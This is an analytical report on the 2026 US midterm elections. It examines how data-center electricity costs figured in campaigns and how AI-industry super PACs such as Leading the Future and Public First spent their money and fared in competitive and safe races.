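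The upset surprised people mainly because few had been watching the race. Analysts had rated the seat safely Republican until late in the campaign, and nearly all of them underestimated the Democrats nationally. Trump had won the district by 12 points. If it had moved exactly as the country did, the Democrats would have won it by about 4, which is roughly what happened. This differs from the view of Dan Cassino, a political scientist at Fairleigh Dickinson University, who told Hayes and Yi that the upset went beyond a normal wave election.

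Van Drew's margin fell by about 22 points from 2024, when he won by 17 points and ran ahead of Trump. That was around 5 points more than the fall in the Republican margin in House races nationally. Data centers could have contributed to the larger drop. New Jersey households had also seen some of the country's sharpest increases in electricity bills, and the state's Democrats had been campaigning on them since 2025.

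Other explanations fit the result at least as well. The Inquirer's *Gov. Mikie Sherrill said she's calling in support for Zack Mullock* reported that the expected Democratic wave had drawn new spending to the race in its last weeks. At a rally just before the election, Sherrill talked about Mullock's local family and promised that he would not take a "loyalty oath" to any president. The promise was aimed at Van Drew, who had won the seat as a Democrat in 2018, switched parties a year later and pledged Trump his "undying support". Salant (2026), in *Democratic blue wave washes away Van Drew in 2nd District*, attributed the result to the same kind of wave that first put Van Drew in office.

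Van Drew was one of the leading opponents of offshore wind farms, but Heatmap News' *A Chief Antagonist of Offshore Wind Loses His Seat* (2026) pointed out that Mullock opposed offshore wind too. This made it harder for Mullock to accuse Van Drew of blocking new power while bills rose.

Aronoff treated this race as a sign that the data center issue helped Democrats across the country. Comparing precinct results in Vineland with those in similar towns far from the site could test that. Cape May would be a poor comparison because Mullock probably gained votes there as its mayor.

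### Candidates who used the issue and lost

Few accounts of the election describe a Democrat who campaigned hard on data centers and lost in November, largely because national reporters wrote mainly about upsets and statewide races, most of which Democrats won. Many of the more than 700 candidates who ran digital ads about data centers must have lost.

Winder is one Democrat who used the issue and lost, although primary voters may simply have thought Mullock, a sitting mayor, was the stronger candidate. Tech Oversight's review of campaign ads included one from Nebraska's Senate race that attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Ricketts kept his seat, but the race is only a partial example because his challenger, Dan Osborn, was an independent and the ad was more about tax breaks than data centers. Trump had also carried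 Nebraska by about 20 points, so a shift equal to the national one would not have been enough to beat Ricketts.

The clearest failures were Republicans who turned against data centers to some degree and lost: Abbott, Tom Tiffany in Wisconsin, Stacy Garrity in Pennsylvania and Mike Rogers in Michigan. From January to August, the Republican side spent more than $22 million on ads mentioning data centers and the Democratic side more than $21 million, according to NPR's analysis of AdImpact data. Democrats ran 127 different ads and Republicans ran 67.

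These defeats suggest that opposing data centers was not enough to outweigh voters' other reasons for rejecting Republicans. They are weaker evidence of whether the issue helped Democrats, since voters may have doubted that a Republican would oppose Trump on it.

In August, the Republican Senate committee called data centers a decisive issue in Ohio. But the operatives from both parties who spoke to the *New York Post* shortly before the election thought the message was performing poorly. Both judgments could have been right at the time. An attack that works in July, when voters first hear it, can wear out by October, when both candidates are repeating it. Ohio was also an unusually favorable place for the message, because large projects were under way there and Brown could connect his opponent to them.

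Ad spending offers a rough check on what campaigns believed. On October 31, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported a total of $173 million, nearly four times the figure NPR had reported for the period to early September. Newsweek later estimated that the Democratic side had spent $140 million, which would leave about $33 million for everyone else. If these figures count the same kinds of ads, which is far from certain, Republicans added little after August while Democrats multiplied their spending more than sixfold. That would be consistent with Republicans having given up on the message while Democrats stuck with it, whatever some of their operatives thought of it. It would not show that the ads changed votes, because campaigns reserve airtime in advance.

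### Bills, tax breaks and corruption in one message

Many Democrats campaigned on data centers even though few voters named the subject as their top concern. One reason is that an ad about a data center could also address prices and corruption, which about 90 percent of voters rated as crucial or major factors.

The argument was roughly that a household's electricity bill had gone up while a technology company, helped by a state tax break, was building a data center that used enormous amounts of power. The argument continued that the company's executives or investors gave money to politicians and the incumbent had supported the project, so voters were subsidizing the incumbent's friends. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption" and that people felt data center builders had "worked the system".

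Brown's Wood County ad used the tax break and the billionaires. Andrews also used the super PAC money, which let her portray Graham's position as bought by the industry. According to Tech Oversight, the ads it reviewed most often linked data centers and large technology companies to either the cost of living or corruption in Washington. The group compared this with 2018, when House Democrats attacked Republicans over favors to health insurers and gained 41 seats. MS NOW described the same strategy in September, reporting that data centers might not be a top concern but gave Democrats an opening to talk about the cost of living (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Environmental Group Bet on Data Center Backlash*).

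This also helps explain why changing position did so little for Abbott and Husted. Promising to end tax breaks doesn't answer an accusation about who benefited from the old ones. Husted's bill on grid costs addressed future electricity charges, not his record in state government.

The message combines two separate costs. A sales-tax exemption reduces state revenue but does not directly affect electricity rates, which a data center can raise whether or not it pays sales tax. Ending the exemptions would save Ohio money, but it would lower household electricity bills only if companies built less there as a result.

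Because the message combined these complaints, its effect is hard to attribute to any one of them. A voter in Toledo who decided to support Brown after seeing his ad may have been moved by the data center, her bill, the $2.5 billion or the word "billionaires". An ad about another company with a tax break might have had the same effect.

### How much the issue would have had to add

A case study can't show how Brown or Andrews would have done without data centers as an issue, but the margins give some idea of how large the effect had to be to change who won.

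| Race | Trump's lead in 2024 (points) | Democrat's lead in 2026 (points) | Shift (points) | Net switchers needed to change the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | 17.9 | about 4 (86% counted) | about 22 | about 2% of voters |
| Ohio, Senate | 11 | about 5 | about 16 | about 2.5% |
| Texas, governor | 14 | about 7 | about 21 | about 3.5% |
| Texas, Senate | 14 | about 12 | almost 26 | about 6% |
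| New Jersey's 2nd district | over 12 | nearly 5 (70% counted) | about 17 | about 2.5% |

The last column is half the Democrat's lead, because each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes. The survey evidence makes a net switch of 1 percent plausible nationally, but that would not have decided any of these races. The effect could have been larger where campaigns spent millions on the issue and projects were nearby. A net switch of 2 or 2.5 percent is possible in Ohio or South Carolina, though the results can be explained without it. Deciding the Texas race would have required an effect several times the plausible national one.

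States where data centers were a bigger issue did not consistently shift further toward Democrats. Ohio, where data centers dominated the Senate campaign, shifted no more than the country as a whole. South Carolina and Texas shifted more, but so did Kansas, which has far fewer data centers. This does not rule out an effect. Brown might have fallen short of the national shift without his ads, and the national shift may include votes that Republicans lost over electricity bills.

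A small effect from the data center issue is most likely to have mattered in Minnesota's 1st district. Jake Johnson, the Democrat whose billboard contrasted lower prices with data centers, led the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, by 324 votes on the first count. Finstad asked for a recount, which Johnson won on December 3, according to an AP story published by ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026). Officials counted more than 325,000 ballots by hand, and the lead barely changed, according to MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026).

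If 162 of Johnson's voters had chosen Finstad instead, the race would have been a tie. That is about one voter in 2,000. The data center issue may well have moved that many people to Johnson, but so may gasoline prices, the war with Iran or a few good town hall meetings.

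## Where the AI super PACs spent their money

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so Annie Andrews could tell South Carolina voters who was paying to support Darline Graham. According to their filings, AI super PACs spent about $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle. Most of the money went to primaries, and more than a quarter of the total went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan.

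### The two main networks

Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation under one national standard, started in August 2025. Its founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future's main committee collects donations and passes them to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. The main committee sent each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

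Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs have reported raising. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, Tech Influence Watch, lists their donations. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025.

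In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July, its super PACs had reported only $75.8 million, by Citation Needed's count. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Some may have been pledges, including a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never arrived.

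Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, is harder to trace. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, can also keep its donors secret. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred any use of the money to influence federal elections, although news outlets had widely assumed it would pay for campaign ads. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it attached a similar condition and announced it publicly.

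The donations may still have helped Public First's election work indirectly. Tax rules allow this type of nonprofit to campaign for candidates as long as that is not its main activity, which usually means spending less than half its budget on campaigning. Anthropic's $40 million for public education lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on elections, and also raises the spending limit by increasing the total budget.

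The network's super PACs disclose some donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with $1 million, and several of his employees with between $250,000 and $1 million each. But Jobs and Democracy, the arm that supports Democrats, received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action in the second quarter alone, and outsiders can't tell who gave that money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and the source of most of the rest was unknown.

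| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million, apparently without most transfers from the nonprofit |
| Spent on federal candidates | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Money left | Just over $20 million after the election | About $0.5 million in the main committee on September 30 |

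The figures for money raised and spent come from Citation Needed. By these figures, Leading the Future raised roughly $23 million that it neither kept nor spent on federal candidates. That money would have gone to staff, consultants and transfers to other groups, such as $3 million to a state committee in Florida.

### Smaller groups and state committees

Late in the campaign, Leading the Future's backers added another committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favored data centers. It began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, also supports the industry and said it would spend $100 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes these groups as all seeking federal preemption of state AI laws and the defeat of lawmakers who want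 tougher rules.

Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists Forge the Future, for state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, for Illinois. Two others, American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and META California, with $20 million, were dormant at the time of the tracker's count. Meta's committees had spent a total of $1.9 million by then.

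Several smaller groups favored stricter rules. Tech workers and Democratic organizers started the Guardrails Alliance, and in July some OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000 to it. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which focused on AI regulation. Groups outside the two main networks account for about $18 million of the $79 million total.

### Why the published totals differ

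The $79 million figure comes from White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, and covers independent expenditures on 68 House and Senate seats. Independent expenditures are the FEC's term for what super PACs spend for or against candidates. The total includes spending by groups that want stricter rules as well as by those that want lighter ones.

Four days earlier in Newsweek, Rouhandeh put pro-AI spending at just over $29 million. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) covered only the two main networks. Larger numbers usually measure donations rather than spending on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) added up what a few AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* used tax and other public records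 as well as FEC filings, so it could include committees active only in state elections.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouhandeh | October 30 | Spending on candidates by pro-AI groups | Over $29 million |
| The Intercept | October 30 | Spending on candidates by the two main networks | $59 million |
| White | November 3 | Spending on federal candidates by all AI super PACs | $79 million |
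| Campaign Legal Center | September 29 | Donations from a few large AI donors | Over $180 million |
| Tech Oversight | June 12 | Money raised by 17 committees | Over $237 million |

Most of the gap between $29 million and $79 million can be explained. Rouhandeh counted another $21 million from groups skeptical of AI, for a total of $50 million. He also seems to have left out the Manhattan primary, where the two networks fought over Alex Bores. He wrote that only two candidates had received more than $1 million in support from skeptical groups. Bores was not one of them, although Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Rouhandeh's $29 million is also almost exactly what Leading the Future spent on everyone except Bores. Adding both networks' spending on Bores brings the total to about $73 million. The remaining $6 million could come from late spending or from different decisions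 about which groups to include.

White found that $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans, but the same primary makes the industry's support for Democrats look greater than it was. Money spent against Bores counts as helping a Democrat because his rivals were Democrats too. Without his race, the split is close to even, at about $27 million for Democrats and $29 million for Republicans.

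FEC data also leave out a good deal of political spending. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and telling people to call him about AI safeguards. An ad like this can count as education because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Build American AI runs similar campaigns for the other side, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported plans for a multimillion-dollar one. The federal figures also exclude spending on state races.

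Even reported super PAC spending can be hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized Sledge's findings. The totals above may already include some of that money, since a super PAC can buy ads through a company it hires. A watchdog group argues that using these corporations hides who finally received the money and breaks disclosure rules. The network denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg (2026) reported on a complaint to the FEC in May.

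### New York's 12th district

The 12th district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and Bores, a state assembly member, was one of the candidates to succeed him. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future wants Congress to override laws like this one, and it made Bores its main target.

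Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That is more than a fifth of the network's spending on federal candidates. It would be a strange use of money if the only aim was to keep one opponent out of the House, where a new member has little power. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the spending was really meant to influence other politicians who might be considering support for strict AI rules. If they saw Bores lose after a costly campaign against him, they might decide the subject was not worth the risk.

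Some of Think Big's ads against Bores could appeal to voters who didn't share the industry's views. They criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software federal immigration officers use. Bores has said he left the company over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors.

Public First responded by spending about $15 million in support of Bores, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him. (Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million.) Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists the television, digital and newspaper ads and the truck billboard that Jobs and Democracy bought in the last ten days. The Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 and You Can Push Back $85,000. It was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Outside groups spent more than $40 million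 in total, so around $17 million came from groups outside the two networks.

On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centers and campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores, but because Lasher also supported AI regulation, the group seems not to have gained a friendlier vote in Congress.

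It is also doubtful that Leading the Future's money caused Bores's defeat. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. Calvin said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

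Both men had reason to say so, and the polling fits other explanations. A little-known candidate in a crowded field often starts in single digits and rises as voters learn who is running. Bores also had $15 million of favorable advertising. Calvin could answer that Public First would never have spent so much on Bores if Leading the Future had left him alone, which is probably right. But in that case the attack helped Bores mainly by prompting his allies to spend, and the ads against him may still have lost him the last few thousand votes.

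Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When asked about it, co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this restraint as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The group may also have seen little to gain from claiming credit, because the winner held much the same views as the loser.

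The attempt to frighten other politicians does not appear to have worked well. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won a state Senate nomination after openly attacking AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. By October, Sledge was seeing general election candidates compete to appear more supportive of AI regulation. Some politicians may still have stayed quiet because of what happened to Bores, but there would be no record of that.

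### Other primaries

The networks did better in less prominent primaries. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican nomination in North Carolina's 1st district. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, who won the Republican nomination in Alabama's 2nd. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 on Manny Rutinel, who won the Democratic nomination in Colorado's 8th. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

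Three successes are weak evidence of the money's effect, because a super PAC can choose candidates who are already likely to win. In Massachusetts' 6th district, for example, Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh, who was already 15 to 20 points ahead of his Democratic rivals. White argues that donors spend this way to buy or reward loyalty and to improve the win rate they can advertise.

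Voters often could not tell that an ad came from the AI industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The ad supporting one of them, Chris Gober, a lawyer running for an open House seat, did not mention AI. Names such as American Mission and Defending Our Values did not mention it either. Both networks used ads and names like these, although Public First's position on regulation was more popular.

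### The retreat before November

The two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, although Axios had suggested in July that the biggest spending might still be ahead. Leading the Future, whose main account held $31.5 million in July, had spent $7.4 million on the general election as of October 26 and still had $34 million in hand.

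The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report summarized in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The exception was Graham's race. The network has now reported spending $5.2 million to support her over the whole cycle, including her primary runoff. Newsweek's figure of $4.5 million is lower because it doesn't include later filings.

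Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That is about $3 million of the $59 million he was tracking, less than Graham alone received, so he must have counted part of her money as primary spending or treated her seat as safe for some of the period. White calculated that 72 percent of tech money went to competitive races, but she included close primaries and combined AI groups with cryptocurrency groups, which spent $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone.

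Leading the Future also sought more Democratic allies. Isenstadt reported that in May it endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs regulation. It endorsed more Democrats in late September. Republicans still received more of its support, $18.8 million compared with $10.6 million for Democrats.

Neither network consistently sided with one party. In Florida's 25th district, Think Big spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the Republican arm of Public First, which favors stricter AI rules, spent $857,000 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer.

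### Explanations for the retreat

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On this account, the super PACs held back because their help had become a liability. The best evidence for this is Andrews's attacks on Graham over the industry's money. Other Republicans in close races would have had good reason to avoid the same help.

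The networks might have spent more on primaries anyway. Fewer people vote in them, and voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so the same ad campaign should have more influence. In a district as safe as New York's 12th, the primary is also the only contest worth spending on. But the cryptocurrency groups that the AI networks took as their model spent heavily in general elections in Ohio and Nebraska, which makes it more likely that something specific to AI kept Leading the Future out of general elections.

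Another reason the money went to safe seats, according to Sledge, is that a few allies in Congress can be enough to stop a bill, whether or not they come from close districts. This would better explain where the network spent its $10 million than why it left twice as much in the bank.

A shortage of donations cannot explain the restraint, though one major donor lost enthusiasm. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". Employees had criticized his donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published ten days earlier, stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that no outside group spoke for it. However,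 Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, was among those who had advised on setting up Leading the Future.

In early October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. That description fits poorly, because OpenAI said it had not paid for any of the spending and Altman had an interest in distancing his company from it. He also spoke a month before the general election, when the industry's candidates had won several primaries. His remark makes more sense as a comment on the industry's reputation, which had worsened while the super PACs were spending.

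Leading the Future can carry its remaining $20 million into the 2028 elections. Members of the new Congress will know about the money when they vote on preemption, so it can influence them even if the group never spends it.

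## How candidates backed by AI and crypto super PACs fared

The AI super PACs stayed out of most competitive races in November, and most of the candidates they backed in the others lost. Party explains nearly all of the results. With one exception, the Republicans they supported in these races lost and the Democrats won, whether the money came from the network that wants light regulation or the one that wants stronger safeguards.

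### Results in competitive races

The morning after the vote, Sataua matched the two networks' spending with early vote counts. The amounts below cover the whole election cycle, including the primaries.

| Candidate | Network | Amount | Result on November 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana's 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
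| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina's 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida's 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Scott Singer (R), Florida's 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Graham's total includes money from Building the Future. Flint conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag, before the Associated Press called the race. At that margin, the result would have changed if about 3 percent of the district's voters had switched their votes.

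In Florida, Public First spent more than three times as much on Singer as Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost by 5 points. (CNBC put the support for Moskowitz somewhat higher, at $310,000.)

Public First can take little credit for Ricketts's win. According to White, it supported him in his primary, months before he faced the independent Dan Osborn. The crypto network Fairshake then spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times what Public First had spent. Public First can take more credit in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. But Rhett Marques, whom it had supported in his primary in Alabama's 2nd district, lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

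Leading the Future also spent its money for Buckhout on her primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance, which favors stricter AI rules, spent $612,000 against her. The Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept his seat.

In these races, the networks helped two Democrats, who both won, and six Republicans, five of whom lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks, backed four Senate candidates, who all lost. It spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and bought an ad for Roger Marshall in Kansas.

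A national swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain one House race in California, where Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat with ties to the technology industry, lost to a progressive challenger. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* called the race an "AI proxy battle". However, Gomez may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and the article's two writers campaign against the industry.

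### Safe seats

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the two industries' super PACs won every race in which their victory was never in doubt.

White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or as only leaning toward one party, and she uses polls to judge primaries. On election day, she classified 105 of the 171 contests in which crypto or AI groups had spent money as safe. Those contests, 61 percent of the total, received 18 percent of the money. The main networks supported no underdogs.

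Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million in general-election money on candidates in safe seats, so their victories provide almost no evidence of whether the money worked.

### Fairshake's 92 percent success rate

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races. White found that Fairshake's results in competitive races were very different from those in races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite.

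| Races | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| All, by White's count | 84 of 92 | 91% |
| Fairshake's candidate favored | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive, including primaries | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The two totals differ by only one race and two wins, which hardly matters. The backed candidates were favorites in 80 percent of the races, and those races accounted for 80 points of the success rate. The competitive races added the other 11. Choosing sides by coin flip in 18 races would produce at least 10 wins about 41 percent of the time.

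Fairshake could have raised its win rate further at little cost by backing more favorites. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, or roughly $3.9 million in all. That was about 2 percent of the industry's spending, but those seats made up a quarter of its list. Spending the same amount on each of another 100 favorites would have cost $15 million and raised Fairshake's win rate from 91 to 96 percent without changing the result of any race.

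Fairshake's record looks worse when measured in dollars, because about half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. Three general-election defeats account for $58.6 million of that: Jon Husted's in Ohio, which was by far the most expensive, and those of two House Republicans, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin. Steil chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Fairshake's only win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, and about 81 percent of its money in such races went to the losing side.

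The win rate also depends on which races are counted. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reported on November 4 that Fairshake had won 29 of 34 races, or 85 percent, with several races still undecided. That count appears to leave out the primaries, since 34 is the sum of the 32 House candidates Fairshake had supported and the two Senate races in which it had spent heavily. Of the six House candidates on whom it had spent at least $1 million, three had won.

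Candidates who win a primary with a super PAC's help and then lose in November are also hard to score. White's breakdown of all crypto spending includes four such candidates, whom the groups spent $1.8 million supporting. None of the four will vote in Congress, though a super PAC network could count them as successes because its money was for the primary.

### The AI networks by the same method

Leading the Future spent general-election money on three of the candidates on Sataua's list, and only Moskowitz won. Less than 5 percent of the money went to Moskowitz, and most of it went to Graham. On November 4, White didn't include Florida's 25th among the competitive races, which suggests that she considered Moskowitz the favorite, so his win may not belong in the comparison. Without him, the network won none of its competitive general elections, though two or three races are too few to support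 a percentage.

Leading the Future's record over the whole cycle depends mostly on how one counts the Manhattan primary. The group spent $37.6 million on federal candidates. By the latest filings, about $6.3 million of that, or 17 percent, went to supporting Graham, Flint and Buckhout, who all lost in November. If the $8.1 million spent against Alex Bores counts as a success because he lost, the share of spending that failed stays near 17 percent, not counting any other primary defeats. If it counts as a failure because the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports AI regulation, the share rises to 38 percent.

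Public First looks worse on this measure. It spent about $15 million of its $23.3 million supporting Bores, who lost. With Singer and Marques included, 72 percent of its money was spent on the losing side.

Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought neither side had gotten what it wanted. He told Fortune (2026) that Public First had hoped to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and then promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores, so Bores's defeat hurt Public First's ability to claim a victory more than it hurt the group's policy goals.

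### Whether campaign money changes results

Success rates can't show how a candidate would have done without the money. Field experiments give better evidence of a campaign's effect because they compare voters randomly chosen for contact with similar voters who weren't. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of these experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on candidate choice in a general election was zero.

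Most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, but super PACs spend much of their money on television ads, and there is stronger evidence that those win votes. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, examined elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets. It found that candidates with an advertising advantage gained votes, and that the gains were larger in lower-level races than in presidential ones. The effects may not last. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized the timing of ads in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, they found a strong effect that had largely faded within a couple of weeks.

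In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so differences in their appeal would mostly cancel out. He found that an extra $100,000 of campaign spending in 1990 prices, or roughly $250,000 today, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

At that rate, Public First's $857,000 would have added at most about 1.1 points to Singer's vote share, and he needed another 2.6 to catch Moskowitz. Leading the Future's $590,000 would have added at most 0.8 points for Flint, who was 2.9 short. These estimates are generous because Levitt measured spending by the candidates themselves. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay market prices and so get fewer ads for the same money.

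The spending could therefore have helped both men without changing who won. It could also have hurt them if voters disliked the source, as Annie Andrews hoped they would in South Carolina. Few voters in Montana or Florida probably knew the money came from AI donors, so a backlash there seems less likely.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact could persuade voters in primaries, which supports the AI networks' decision to spend most of their money there. White's *Election results* reports that primary spending by crypto and AI groups achieved its aim in 80 of 88 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in four. Measured by dollars, the success rate was 72 percent. Both figures include many candidates who needed no help.

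The record in competitive primaries is more informative. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on them, and 64 percent of that money supported winners. They spent nearly $8 million backing Andy Barr, who won Kentucky's Republican Senate primary and then the seat in November (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). They spent another $10 million opposing Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, but she won by nearly 8 points. As with the AI networks' primary successes, this record may be due more to the groups' choice of candidates than to their ads.

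### The effect of a Democratic wave on success rates

In November, a super PAC's success rate mostly reflected which party it supported. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses FEC filings through November 13, found that 44 percent of the $3.2 billion in outside general-election spending in called races backed winners. The largest partisan groups had success rates far from that average.

| Super PAC | Purpose | Spending in called races | Share backing winners |
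|---|---|---|---|
| WinSenate | Elect Democrats to the Senate | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Elect Democrats to the House | $275.8 million | 91% |
| Defend American Jobs | Fairshake's arm for Republicans | $72.5 million | 22% |
| CLF | Elect Republicans to the House | $221.5 million | 4% |
| SLF PAC | Elect Republicans to the Senate | $345.1 million | 3% |

Fairshake's Republican arm did well compared with the Republican Party's own allies, mainly because Ricketts survived. Leading the Future's figure of less than 5 percent in competitive races is close to that of the main Republican groups, so AI isn't needed to explain its record there. These results don't show that Democratic ads worked and Republican ads didn't.

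PaidForPolitics also found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent. This is consistent with the 44 percent figure because Republican groups spent heavily in a few races that they lost. It doesn't show that money wins elections, since donors prefer to support candidates who are already likely to win.

In These Times reported that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, and presented the defeats as evidence that technology money had backfired. Like Newsweek's count of AI boosters, this figure lacks a comparison with similar incumbents.

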